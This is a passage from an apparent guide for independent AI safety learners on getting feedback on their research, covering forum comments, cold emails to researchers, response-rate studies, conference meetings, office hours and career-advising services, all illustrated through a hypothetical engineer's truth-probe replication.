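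People in the thread replied that written discussion reaches more readers, stays searchable and makes it harder to dodge a point. Someone who worked mostly alone said he would value more comments, but wasn't surprised that people who could go to research retreats didn't write them. One proposal was to pay a note-taker to publish researchers' conversations. Shah had published a summary of his private exchange, though he doubted that even he would understand the original messages two months later. The thread's author suggested that researchers stop feeling obliged to reply, which Shah found hard to do.

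These are a few people's reasons from 2019, but time is still a problem. In the later discussion of reviews, Shah said that he did give authors feedback, usually on papers and in private, but that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. An unaffiliated learner looking at a quiet comment section doesn't see most of the feedback that researchers give each other.

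### The 2021 attempt at peer review

adamShimi's request for suggestions was the start of an attempt to fix this. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret planned to review a range of Alignment Forum posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. One commenter warned that public reviews could be distressing and might put people off writing. adamShimi thought that anyone publishing openly would value a thoughtful review, but agreed that the three should warn authors first.

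The three reviewers started with *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. An organiser of LessWrong's annual review later agreed with the author that the reviewers had misdescribed what his argument depended on, which suggests that even careful reviewers can misread a post.

In the second review, from June 2021, Jérémy Perret summarised a research agenda by Abram Demski about teaching AI systems to follow human norms when no single piece of feedback is fully reliable. Perret then made specific objections that an author could act on. He said that Demski's main example, language, has no single correct standard for a system to approach, and that the technical section at the end was for a different audience and belonged in its own post. He also said that Demski hadn't argued that the properties he wanted were critical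 for safety, although Demski did so in a later piece.

No third review seems to have followed. The group doesn't appear to have published how many hours the reviews took or why it stopped. The three volunteers probably stopped because the work was slow and brought little reward, and because at two reviews in under four months they would never have covered much of the forum.

*An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) described plans for a newer project, a journal with paid, named reviewers. It would open for submissions in April at the earliest and eventually aim to publish within about a month. It would begin with theoretical and conceptual work, with no plans yet to take replications of experiments, so the engineer's write-up wouldn't qualify.

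### Smaller requests

The engineer can also get answers in an open thread, where LessWrong's guide sets a much lower bar than it does for posts. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, several newcomers introduced themselves and got friendly replies and reading suggestions. Fellows from Dovetail, a research programme on the theory of agents, also posted introductions, partly to earn their first karma. These seem to have received no replies, even though one fellow asked for literature on a fairly technical question. An open thread is probably a better place to ask whether something has been done before than to ask whether a proof is correct.

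She could also put a single graph and a question in a short-form post, which takes minutes to write, but fewer people may notice it. One user avoided sharing links in either short-form posts or open threads because he expected them to get lost among other material.

Her best option is probably to comment on a recent post by someone whose opinion she wants. The author is already thinking about the subject and may feel some of Shah's obligation to reply. Good comments can also build a reputation. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, an administrator said that one expected route to membership was writing LessWrong comments that get promoted.

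The comment should address the author's own question. One researcher in the 2019 thread complained about criticism that amounted to a different conversation from the one he wanted to have. It should also arrive early, because comments on posts more than two weeks old often get no answer. Under a new post about truth probes, she might write:

> I tried a similar probe on a model with 1 billion parameters. It reached 78% accuracy, but only 70% once I matched the true and false statements for length. Did you match lengths in your data? If you did, I'd guess the small model is the problem rather than the method.

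The author can answer in one line and has a reason to, because the same flaw might affect the post's results. If the author asks for details, the engineer has found a specialist who wants to read her eight pages.

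## Cold emails and direct messages to researchers

The engineer can write directly to a specialist, by email or through a forum's private messages, instead of waiting for one to come across her post. A cold email is sent without an introduction to someone the sender has never met. It involves no moderators or votes, and a good answer can address her exact problem. But many cold emails get no answer, and the sender rarely finds out why.

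### What the recipient has to decide

Neel Nanda gets more emails from strangers than he can answer. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that he looks at each one briefly and that there is a decent chance he will reply if he can do it within a minute. His bar for anything longer is pretty high. In *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* (Nanda and Jemima, 2025), he says he tries to estimate how much good he would do by helping the sender, which he admits is very hard to judge from a few lines.

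If a researcher gets ten requests a week from strangers for half an hour of her time, and can grant only one, she might spend twenty seconds on each message. A sender whose best evidence of promise is in the fourth paragraph or an attachment will probably lose to someone who put it in the second line. A sender who asks a question that takes a minute to answer can avoid this competition, because the researcher can reply without first deciding whether the sender is promising.

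### What to put in the message

Nanda and his co-author were writing for people at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conferences, where attendees message each other to arrange meetings. Their five-part structure works just as well for email:

- **Background**, in one or two sentences. The closer the reader's field is to the sender's, the more detail is useful. The name of a former collaborator in interpretability means something to Nanda and nothing to a molecular biologist.
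- **Evidence of promise**, with one to three examples. These needn't be credentials. A personal project, a prize or a recommendation from someone the reader trusts will do, and Nanda takes a record of self-study as evidence of conscientiousness.
- **The help wanted**, in a paragraph at most, and ideally tied to a decision the sender is about to make.
- **Why this reader**, unless it's obvious.
- **One concrete question**, which shows that the sender has thought about the problem and lets the reader check whether he is the right person to ask.

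Many people find the second part embarrassing. Nanda wants them to boast anyway, and suggests introducing the list by saying that the reader must get a lot of emails and that the list might help with prioritising them.

The advice comes with two sample messages. In the first, an undergraduate has replicated a paper on how models refuse requests, links to the results, and asks whether linear probes or sparse autoencoders would suit the next project. In the second, a software engineer with little machine-learning experience describes speeding up a data pipeline by 30%, then asks how to learn the field, how to prove his skills, where to apply, and why he keeps failing CV screens. The first seems much easier to answer. The engineer in our example also has a replication, so her message should be closer to the first.

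Hobbhahn's warning about asking too early applies to emails too. One researcher who hires for AI governance roles finds that junior people usually ask about project ideas they have worked on for less than half an hour, which are still too vague to judge. The researcher suggested first spending a couple of hours on the literature, a detailed plan and some early testing, but wasn't sure whether that was asking too much.

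*Guidelines for cold messaging people*, a post written after its author received five to ten hard questions from a stranger, recommends that senders explain where they found the recipient's address, make it easy to decline, and include their questions in the first email. A sender who only asks permission to send questions makes the recipient reply before seeing them.

Readers of that post described ways to make answering easier. One had emailed an expert on bird aerodynamics and mentioned having a PhD in physics, which let the expert use physics jargon and send a very short, very helpful answer. Another recalled a story about a high school student who wanted to interview a writer. The student drafted the writer's answers from her published work and asked her to correct any mistakes. The writer was delighted because she could so easily say yes.

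Long material is better linked than included in the message. Nanda won't read a 3,000-word email, but he likes a one-paragraph summary with a link to a document he can open if he is interested.

### Rewriting the engineer's email

The engineer's first attempt might look like this:

> **Subject:** Your research
>
> Dear Professor,
>
> I am a software engineer who is passionate about AI safety, and I was fascinated by your work on truth probes. I have been exploring this area for the past few months and attach an eight-page report. I would be grateful for any feedback. I would also love to hear how you got into the field and whether you think interpretability will matter in the long run. Would you be open to mentoring me, or to a 30-minute call?

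The recipient would have to open the attachment to learn that the sender ran an experiment. She asks for five things, each of which would take more than a minute, and she could have sent the same email to anyone who works on probes.

A better version goes to the paper's first author:

> **Subject:** Truth probes on a 1B model: has anyone tried several sizes?
>
> Hi [name],
>
> I'm a software engineer and I do interpretability research in the evenings. I repeated the main experiment from your truth-probe paper on a 1B-parameter model. The probe scored 78%, compared with your 91%. Its score fell to 70% after I matched the true and false statements for length. A one-page summary and the code are here: [link]. I could spend the next month running this on four more model sizes. **Do you know if anyone has already tried that, published or not?** I'm asking you because people who want to extend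 the paper probably write to you first. A one-word answer would help a lot, and I'll understand if you're too busy.

This email has all five parts in about 115 words. The question is in the subject line and again in bold because Nanda advises senders to assume the reader may stop at any point. The sender can't answer the question herself with a literature search.

She most wants a critique of her experiment, though she hasn't asked for one. An author who reads that accuracy fell to 70% may well say why he thinks it did, and if he answers her first question, she can ask about her controls in the next email.

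### Emails written by chatbots

A chatbot can draft a cold email in seconds, and recipients have noticed. In *Bad advice to aspiring students* (2026), Zaman, a professor at Boston University, describes two years of uncannily similar emails from prospective graduate students, mostly in Pakistan. He thinks most of the senders used generative AI. Colleagues in Pakistan told him that students use it partly to avoid grammatical mistakes, but he finds this a weak excuse and wants them to improve their English instead.

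In *How to Email a Professor and Actually Get a Response*, a computer science professor who gets hundreds of cold emails complains about students who paste in her latest abstract and call it "resonating" or "intriguing". She says ChatGPT has edited other emails so heavily that she can't tell which ideas were the student's. Fowlie (2026), in *Sincerity*, objects that people who send generated emails don't mean what they say. His example is a student who tells a model to say whatever it takes to get a summer research placement.

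The professor's complaint matters most for someone like the engineer, who wants feedback on her own ideas. Praise is also useless as evidence now that it takes no effort to write. Her 70% result is better evidence, but a model could have run the experiment or made up the number, so she should link to the code and be ready to explain her choices. As with her forum post, she can use a chatbot as a critic and type the changes herself, since a slightly clumsy sentence will probably do her less harm than a polished one the reader has seen many times.

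AI may also be increasing the number of requests. No one seems to have counted the emails researchers receive, but Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reported that applications to 12 research funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022. If cold emails grew as much and researchers answered the same number, a 10% response rate would fall to about 6%.

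### How often strangers get a reply

Reported response rates range from under 5% to 67%. The highest comes from a field experiment in *What Happens Before?* (Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, 2015). In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes writing to researchers whose papers he was trying to reproduce. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recruited AI researchers for interviews. Another researcher has estimated his own success with cold emails at two stages of his career.

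| Who wrote | To whom | For what | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional prospective PhD students (Milkman and colleagues) | 6,548 professors at American universities | A ten-minute meeting about research | 67% |
| Raff | Authors of 50 machine-learning papers | Answers about their own paper | 52% of papers |
| An established researcher | People whose work interested him | Discussing a paper or starting a project | About 25% |
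| The same researcher, early in his career | As above | As above | About 10% |
| Gates | Authors at two large machine-learning conferences | A paid interview about AI | Under 5% |

Milkman and colleagues emailed each professor once, in 2010. Apart from the student's name, the emails differed only in whether they asked to meet that day or the following Monday. The researchers counted any reply within a week, and nearly all the replies offered some help or guidance. This is the best-designed of the studies, but the engineer would probably get a far lower response rate. Professors need doctoral students, the meeting was short, and there was nothing to read. The researchers also picked professors at random, while a learner tends to write to people she has heard of.

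The names were random too, so differences in reply rates show how professors treat otherwise identical people. For meetings the following week, professors in engineering and computer science were about 11 percentage points less likely to answer women and ethnic minorities, taken together, than white men. The gap was about 25 points in business and 8 in the natural sciences, while in the fine arts it favoured women and minorities by about 7. Across all fields, the gap was about 8 points smaller for same-day meetings. Professors discriminated more in better-paid fields and at private universities, and no less in fields with more women and minorities. Students with Indian and Chinese names did particularly badly, and Zaman's account suggests that recipients may now also suspect a sender in South Asia of having a chatbot write her email.

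Raff's emails are probably the closest match to the engineer's situation, because he too was a stranger asking authors about an experiment he had tried to repeat. But he was an employed researcher, and he counted a paper as answered if any of its authors replied, writing to all of them before recording no reply. If each paper had three authors who decided independently whether to reply, a 52% reply rate per paper would mean only about 22% per person.

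The replies seem to have been useful. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered, and only 1 of the other 24. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that some of that difference may be selection, because authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Large replication projects in other disciplines haven't found a similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff adds that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

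The two lowest rates, from Gates and from the established researcher's early career, are rough estimates. Gates estimated from memory, about emails that offered money and didn't mention AI safety. The people who agreed tended to be sociable, have time, and want to help, talk about their work or earn the money. The established researcher thinks less established senders need to write more specific emails.

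Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often alignment researchers answer unaffiliated learners who ask for critique. A reasonable guess might be a reply rate of 10% to 25% for a specific one-minute question to a junior author, and under 5% for a request to read eight pages.

### Whom to write to

Nanda thinks people too often write to the most prominent person in a field, who gets the most email and has the least time. He encourages people to email someone other than him. A paper's first author, who in machine learning usually did most of the work, is a better choice than the senior academic listed last. Someone who joined his team in the past six months could also answer many technical questions and might have time to mentor a beginner.

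Milkman and colleagues found that assistant professors, the most junior on the tenure track, were only about 3.5 percentage points more likely to reply than full professors. This isn't strong evidence against Nanda's advice, because most full professors aren't famous and all the assistant professors already had faculty jobs. But it suggests that how much email someone gets matters more than their job title.

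The engineer should also check whether a researcher has said how to contact them. Nanda answers every request for mentorship by telling the sender to apply to MATS, so emailing him to ask for it is pointless. Others publish a calendar link or say on their profile that they welcome questions.

Norms are less clear on forums. One LessWrong user, commenting on *Guidelines for cold messaging people*, argued that private messages are almost never the right way to approach a stranger there, and that people should write only to those who have asked for contact. Other readers were divided, leaving the comment with a score of zero after eight votes. Messaging someone is safer after a public exchange of comments with them.

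### Writing to several people

A learner who expects to be ignored can write to more people. If each email has probability p of getting a reply, and the replies are independent, then the chance that n emails produce at least one reply is:

P(at least one reply) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Emails sent | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | More than 99% |

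A learner might spend two hours writing the first email and half an hour adapting it for each further person, so ten emails would take six and a half hours. She can expect one reply at a 10% response rate, and two or three at 25%.

But replies to near-identical emails aren't independent. Suppose the engineer can't tell whether her email is a good one that 19% of recipients would answer or a bad one that 1% would. If both are equally likely, her average response rate is 10%. With ten emails, the good version would get at least one reply 88% of the time and the bad version 10% of the time, so her overall chance of getting a reply is 49% instead of the 65% in the table.

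If all ten emails go unanswered, the chance that she wrote the bad version rises from 50% to 88%, and an eleventh copy has only about a 3% chance of a reply. The chance of a bad version is already 65% after three unanswered emails, so it would be better to send three, wait a week, and rewrite the email before sending more.

Recipients may also notice that the sender has written to other people. The email that prompted *Guidelines for cold messaging people* was full of hard questions and went to several coaches. One of them thought it rude of the sender not to mention the other recipients, because they might all have spent time writing much the same answer. Another reader wondered whether mentioning them would make each recipient leave the reply to someone else. The engineer can avoid the problem by asking each person different questions. She could ask the paper's first author about unpublished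 follow-ups, and ask someone who has worked with small models which layer to probe.

### What an unanswered email shows

As the earlier example suggested, an unanswered email is very weak evidence about the quality of the work. The response rate sets a limit on how strong it can be. Let g be the chance that good work gets a reply and w the chance that weak work does. The likelihood ratio of a silence is then:

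P(silence if the work is good) ÷ P(silence if the work is weak) = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − w)

Since w can't be below zero, this ratio can't be lower than 1 − g. If good work gets a reply only 10% of the time, the ratio is at least 0.90, even if researchers never answer anyone whose work is weak. An engineer who was 25% confident in her replication should still be at least 23% confident after getting no reply. If good work got a reply 25% of the time, she should still be at least 20% confident.

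The true effect is probably smaller still, because many recipients decide whether to reply before they see the work. Suppose one in five recipients opens her link, and those who do reply to 60% of good write-ups and 20% of weak ones, while the rest never reply. The likelihood ratio for getting no reply is then 0.88 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.92.

If the original authors don't reply, she should run more tests of her own before suspecting that her probe scored lower because the published result was wrong. Raff could reproduce almost none of the papers whose authors ignored him, so silence may be a sign of a wrong result. But he may have failed partly because he got no help, and authors have plenty of other reasons for not answering.

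Getting no reply can still hurt. In a comment prompted by Sam Anschell's post *Strangers calling*, one beginner in effective altruism said he had spent many hours on networking and emails, concluded that 90% of the people he wanted to reach were too busy, and mostly talked to ChatGPT instead. Anschell told him that people in technical roles work especially long hours and that the lack of replies was no reflection on him.

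### Following up

In the experiment with fictional students, 95% of the replies arrived within 48 hours and only 0.4% on the seventh day. Someone who has heard nothing after a week has little reason to keep waiting. Milkman and colleagues didn't test reminders, but one short follow-up seems reasonable, especially if the engineer has something new to report. "I've now run a second model size, and the drop is the same" gives the reader a better reason to answer than "just checking you saw this".

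If someone helps the engineer, she should tell them what came of it. Anschell finds such updates motivating, though he thinks one or two are enough. Only about 10% of the people he has helped got back to him with updates or more questions. When the engineer reports that she took the advice, she can ask for something slightly bigger, such as a look at her one-page summary. If the researcher prefers to talk, she can offer a call or a meeting at a conference.

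A learner needn't worry much if a second email goes unanswered. One forum user submitted a technical idea, got a substantive reply, then followed up and heard nothing more. Another user thought the first reply looked like what researchers send when an idea seems intelligent but not promising, and advised reading nothing into the later silence.

### Should researchers answer strangers?

Anschell thinks more people should make time for short career conversations. Over three years he has had short calls or meetings with about 550 people and written exchanges with about 1,000, many of them job-seekers who had lost work in international development. He calculates that if one in a thousand 15-minute conversations leads someone into an effective career, about six weeks of full-time work would produce a whole career's worth of impact. About 40% of the people he spoke to told him they felt more motivated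 afterwards, though he acknowledges that people might say this to be polite.

He hasn't yet seen a conversation that appeared to be a major cause of a career change. That is consistent with his estimate, since at one in a thousand he would have a 21% chance of seeing none in 1,550 exchanges, but it doesn't support the estimate. Advice to job-seekers also takes much less time to give than research feedback. A researcher who spent three hours carefully reading each of a thousand write-ups would need about a year and a half of full-time work, while a thousand one-minute answers would take about 17 hours. Anschell's argument is therefore quite strong for the engineer's rewritten email but weak for her original one.

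Anschell accepts that some people's time is too valuable for calls with strangers, and that others find the calls draining. He suggests that they write down their usual advice once and send people the link. Some academics object to the request itself. One writes in *Academic etiquette & service in the age of GenAI* that she asks favours only of people she has known for several years, or when she can show how they would benefit too. An unaffiliated learner writing to a stranger could meet only the second condition.

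The same academic usually answers strangers with a polite no and a link to resources on her website, and Anschell offers a template for people who want to do something similar. The engineer learns nothing about her probe from a pasted refusal, but she knows that her email arrived and can write to someone else that day.

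## Conference meetings, office hours and career advising

A researcher who won't read the engineer's eight pages may still talk to her for half an hour. Talking is less work for both of them, because he can ask what she did instead of searching the text for it, and neither has to write a careful reply. She could meet him at a conference or during office hours, which a host holds for anyone who signs up. Career advisers also offer free calls, though most of them know more about AI safety jobs than about probes.

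### One-on-one meetings at conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, a series of weekend conferences where many attendees spend most of their time in private meetings rather than at talks. Registered attendees can use an app called Swapcard to read each other's profiles, find a time when both are free, and request a meeting, which usually lasts half an hour. A request to a popular attendee needs as much care as a cold email, though Nanda and Jemima say people can be much more relaxed when writing to anyone less established.

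A single meeting can change a plan. As an undergraduate at her first EA Global, Jemima contacted an expert on China and covid. The expert's advice led her to apply to study in Taiwan instead of China, which then stayed closed. The expert could help because Jemima was asking about a choice she was about to make, and half an hour was enough to explain it.

EA Global is mainly for people who already know effective altruism's ideas well and act on them. Local organisers run EAGx conferences for a broader, more regional audience. Applicants fill out a short form about their work or plans and should hear back within about two weeks, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*.

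Most applicants to EA Global and EAGx conferences seem to get in. EA Cambridge's *EA Cam goes to San Fran*, an invitation to a group trip in early 2026, put EA Global's acceptance rate at 86%. David Solar, an organiser of the May 2026 conference in London, wrote in *David Solar's quick takes* that the bar is lower than people often assume, and that anyone seriously exploring an important problem should apply. Herbert (2026) reports in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* that the December 2025 conference had 906 applications and 517 attendees, or 57%, though some of the others who applied may have been accepted but not attended.

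Attendees in Amsterdam reported an average of 10 new connections. Across ten years of EA Global, average satisfaction was 8.6 out of 10, according to an EA Forum summary of the organisers' anniversary post. In the feedback survey, attendees also rate how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. The organisers don't seem to have published how many attendees get a critique of a piece of work.

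Attending can be expensive for someone who lives far from the host city. The default ticket costs $500, with reductions available, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*. Students and job seekers could request free tickets to the San Francisco conference in February 2026, but the engineer has a salary and would probably pay. EA Cambridge expected flights from Britain to cost about £600. With the ticket and four hotel nights at £150 each, the trip would cost her nearly £1,600 before meals. If three of her meetings were with people who know about probes, she would have paid over £500 for each of them.

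Travel grants help some people, but they are limited. EAGxCDMX, the 2026 conference in Mexico City, normally pays for at most two nights' accommodation, and attendees have to request a free ticket separately. A regional EAGx she can reach by train is much cheaper, but it will probably have fewer interpretability researchers. She can't search the attendee list until she registers, so she should first email two or three specialists to ask whether they are going.

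A technical conference may suit her better. In 2025, the organisers of an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set up a public directory of people in the subfield who wanted to be contacted. Neel Nanda wrote in *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025) that he had always found it frustrating to work out who was there, and hoped people would use the list to meet in the days before the workshop. Everyone on such a list works on roughly the same things as her, which isn't true of a conference that also covers animal welfare and global health.

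### Office hours

Few of the open sessions in 2026 were meant for criticizing finished experiments. *AI Office Hours* (Shagun, 2025) offers free video calls to students, engineers and researchers in AI generally. Since January 2026, Shagun has offered six 15-minute slots a month, first come, first served, with booking opening a month ahead. People can bring study plans, side projects and early research ideas. Shagun won't debug code or review full papers and long drafts, so the engineer could ask which experiment to run next but couldn't ask Shagun to check the one she has done.

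Offers that go further tend to be short-lived. *In the spirit of the season, you can book a call* is a post by an interpretability researcher specialising in sparse autoencoders, who offered to review papers or code, discuss conceptual problems and brainstorm next steps. The researcher welcomed junior researchers and asked people to have a low bar for booking. This is almost exactly what the engineer needs, but the researcher was burnt out on coding and wanted to donate at least 20 hours that month. A learner who sees a post like this would do well to book the same day.

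Other sessions take place in San Francisco. Mox, a coworking space, held an AI safety day with three sets of office hours. The hosts worked on funding, whistleblowing and videos about AI, so someone with a question about probes would have had to find a specialist among the other visitors. Mox also advertises a drop-in session called *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours*. The company Softmax invites researchers and engineers to its office for monthly *Alignment Hours*, informal gatherings with no booked slots.

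BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has launched an online video room that is always open. *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* invites BlueDot's course participants, alumni and wider community to drop in and talk about what they are reading or stuck on. There is no agenda, and the other people in the room may also be beginners. BlueDot also hosted *Inside Pivotal*, a question-and-answer session where a co-director of the Pivotal fellowship described strong applicants. This was useful for people about to apply, but such sessions give everyone the same advice.

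### Who gets a career-advising call

80,000 Hours publishes the most detailed advising numbers. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advising and held 1,317 calls, or 14 per 100 applications, down from 38 per 100 in 2021. These aren't quite acceptance rates, because some people have several calls and others never book the one they are offered. It has since become more selective, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. According to its *Half-year update*, it had four advisers at the end of 2025, who were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the following quarter.

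Applying for 80,000 Hours advising takes about 10 minutes. The head of advising said in a comment under *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that the form has only two substantive questions, about which problems applicants think are most pressing and which careers they are considering. People who aren't mainly interested in AI face a higher bar. Applicants usually hear back within about two weeks.

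Software assesses applications first. 80,000 Hours developed the criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand, according to *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. If the system predicts with high confidence that staff would agree with it, its decision can stand without anyone reading the application. Applicants can ask for another review by email. Acceptance also depends on luck, such as whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable job. A refusal therefore gives the engineer almost no information about her replication, which the two questions don't cover. Anyone can use the organisation's experimental AI adviser without applying.

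Four other services are open to some of the same people. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. Probably Good advises people on careers that help the world, in AI or elsewhere. High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs a programme for experienced workers that includes one-on-one conversations. Volunteers at AI Safety Quest hold 30-minute "navigation calls" with newcomers. None seems to publish an acceptance rate or a typical waiting time.

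| Service | Who gives the advice | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Paid advisers | Average usefulness of 6.03 out of 7 in 2024; 76% of advisees say they changed to a higher-impact plan |
| Successif | Career advisers | Number of sessions and clients |
| Probably Good | Career advisers | More than 85 career moves and 190 changed plans in about 18 months |
| HIP | Facilitators and other professionals | Career transitions, with a few later removed from the count |
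| AI Safety Quest | Trained volunteers, typically not experts in AI safety | None apparent |

These results are weak evidence that the advice works. People apply for a call because they are already thinking about changing careers, so some would have done so without one. A reader asked Probably Good how it separates those people from the ones it influenced, and said the question probably has no complete answer. HIP removed transitions from its count because they never happened, so it is worth asking people again a year later. 80,000 Hours could learn more than most services by following up with applicants who narrowly missed getting a call, since they should resemble those who narrowly got one.

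### Why advisers are better on plans than on experiments

Of the four advisers on the 80,000 Hours page, one has a degree in machine learning and has worked as a research engineer, and the others came from finance, law, and research on AI risk at a consultancy's think tank. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a job advert from 2026, asks for deep knowledge of at least one priority area, such as AI policy or biosecurity. It warns candidates that the people they talk to will often know more about their own field than the candidates do.

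Advisers can still judge a plan, because someone can explain a plan in five minutes and an adviser has heard hundreds of others. At the advert's rate of 10 to 12 calls a week, an adviser has around 500 conversations a year. If the engineer says she will quit her job in March, spend three months on probes and then apply to two fellowships, an adviser can tell her things she couldn't easily find out alone, for example that the deadlines fall before she will have results, or that people with her background usually apply while still employed.

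An experiment doesn't fit into a five-minute summary. A good adviser might ask what else differs between her true and false statements, and that general question could lead her to the problem with sentence length. But the adviser probably won't know which other differences have confounded earlier probes, and has no time to look at her data. Proofs are even harder to discuss this way. A proof can fail at a single line, and the person presenting it will probably leave that line out of the summary because they think it's fine.

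Written advice has the same limits. Simon, an adviser at Successif, answered one person on the EA Forum with a reading list on research engineering and questions about how technical a role the person wanted and what they had enjoyed in past jobs. These questions are sensible for someone choosing a direction, but an adviser can ask them without reading any research.

*Advisors* (2026), AISafety.com's directory of people and organisations offering free calls, listed 19 active services in March. Fifteen were about careers or ways to contribute. The other four included help with grants, law and coaching. Only one service, run by a person who goes by Gurkenglas, offered advice on maths, code and alignment research. According to the directory, Gurkenglas's consultations have had many positive reviews.

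An adviser may be more useful to the engineer for introductions, which would spare her from writing cold emails. Zac Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, credits 80,000 Hours with introducing him to experts, and says this played a big part in his getting an internship at a research institute.

### What happened to Arkose

Arkose was a non-profit that tried to bring experienced machine-learning researchers into AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 of them. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the researchers had only one. Staff explained the risks from advanced AI and how safety research related to the person's expertise. They also suggested jobs and funding, and commented on any plans the person already had. For more detailed questions about research, they could introduce people to 41 experts who had agreed to help.

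The organisation found most of these people itself. Staff built a database of researchers and wrote to between 200 and 500 a week. The overall response rate was only 2.3%, even though the organisation was offering free help. Of the 311 calls, 179 came from emails to authors with papers at NeurIPS or the similar conferences ICML and ICLR. The engineer, who had no machine-learning job or publications, wouldn't have been in its database.

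Arkose sent a feedback form straight after each call. About 52% of participants filled it in, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety, which is 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. If the calls also helped everyone who didn't answer, the share would be 89%. The true share is between these two figures and probably well below 78%, since people who found the call pointless have less reason to fill in a form about it. People also answered within days of a friendly conversation, before they had done much.

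Six months later, Arkose asked people what they had done. It published a chart of the answers and said in its fundraising appeal that people had taken a variety of concrete steps. It withheld individual cases to protect people's privacy. Without a comparison group, a reader can't tell how many of them would have taken the same steps a few months later anyway. Arkose thought speeding up a professor by one to three months would be a great outcome, but an effect that small is hard to detect in any survey.

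Arkose, whose staff had spent a year and a half advising people on their plans, put its total costs at around $1,000 per call. In 2025 it needed about $200,000 on top of its remaining money to survive another year. It had applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and some minor ones. Several said it was close to their bar, but none gave enough. Asked why, Arkose said funders had given it very little feedback, and often none. It guessed that they might worry about clumsy outreach putting senior researchers off the field.

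Other free services could disappear in the same way, because their users don't pay and donors can't easily see what their money buys. The AISafety.com directory marks two services besides Arkose as inactive. *AI Safety Discussion Days*, a series of open video calls that began in 2020, has no further dates planned. HIP ran all its 2025 programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. AI Safety Quest relies on volunteers and had raised $5,100 on its donation page, enough to pay for about five Arkose calls.

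When Arkose closed, its lists of papers and opportunities stayed online, but nobody was left to make introductions. A learner who gets a call with a similar service should ask for introductions during the call and keep in touch directly with the people they meet.

### How to spend half an hour

Suppose the engineer gets a meeting with a PhD student who works on truth probes. The day before, she could send this:

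> Looking forward to tomorrow. Here are one graph and the code from my truth-probe replication: [link]. Accuracy falls from 78% to 70% once I match the statements for length. I'd like to spend most of our time on one question: **what else could the probe be picking up besides truth?**

He can read it in under a minute, and he may think of an answer before they meet. She should assume that he hasn't opened the link, and bring the graph. If he has written about the problem, she should read that first. Nanda and Jemima point out that a meeting is wasted if the expert ends up telling the visitor to read a blog post.

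She should explain the experiment in three minutes and then ask her question. She doesn't need to describe the other fifty-seven hours, because he can ask for anything he needs. If he suggests that the false statements contain more negations, she can open the data and look with him in a minute or two, while the same exchange could take a week by email.

After about twenty minutes she should ask about next steps. She could ask, "If you had a month of evenings, would you run this on four more model sizes, or work on something else?" rather than "Should I carry on?", which invites encouragement. In the last few minutes she can ask who else has worked with small models, and whether he'd mind her using his name when she writes to them.

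With a career adviser, the learner needs a different question and doesn't need the graph. She might say that she has eight hours a week until the summer, and ask whether to extend the replication first or apply to SPAR with what she has. Preparing for either conversation should take about an hour.

### Correcting for politeness

People are usually kinder in conversation than in their private opinions. The PhD student has nothing to gain from telling the engineer, a stranger, that she spent sixty hours of her evenings on something dull, and he would have to see her reaction. Advisers soften their criticism too, and sometimes they should. In its job advert, 80,000 Hours asks for people who can judge what to press on, what to let go, and when a question will shut someone down. The engineer therefore can't know which of her mistakes an adviser chose not to mention.

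She can allow for this with likelihood ratios. Suppose again that she thinks there is a 25% chance that her replication is good enough for a specialist to build on. These numbers are invented:

| What the specialist does | Chance if the work is good | Chance if it is weak | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the project interesting | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 30% |
| Says he would continue, when asked to choose | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 44% |
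| Offers to read the full write-up | 20% | 4% | 5 | 63% |

The compliment barely changes her estimate because he compliments most people. Reading her work would take him an evening, so he offers rarely and mostly when he means it. If he doesn't offer, that is as weak a sign as an unanswered email.

Criticism from a polite person deserves more weight than their praise. If he doesn't call the project interesting, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, and her estimate drops to 10%. "You might want to look at negation at some point" may be a polite way of saying that the result could be an artefact, and she should ask him directly whether he thinks it is.

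Compliments can mislead her most at a conference, where she may get ten in a weekend. Ten independent compliments would raise her estimate from 25% to about 80%, but these are no more independent than the replies to ten copies of the same email.

She can also make it easier for people to be honest. She can ask the PhD student to assume that a reviewer will reject the work and to say why, so that he is giving the reviewer's objection instead of his own. She can also tell him that she is deciding between two projects, which lets him favour one without condemning the other. It is better to ask before she says how excited she is about the result or how long it took.

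She should write down what he said within an hour, keeping as closely as she can to his words. By the next morning, she can easily remember "it could be interesting if the effect survives matching for negation" as "he thought it was interesting".

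## Discord and Slack research communities

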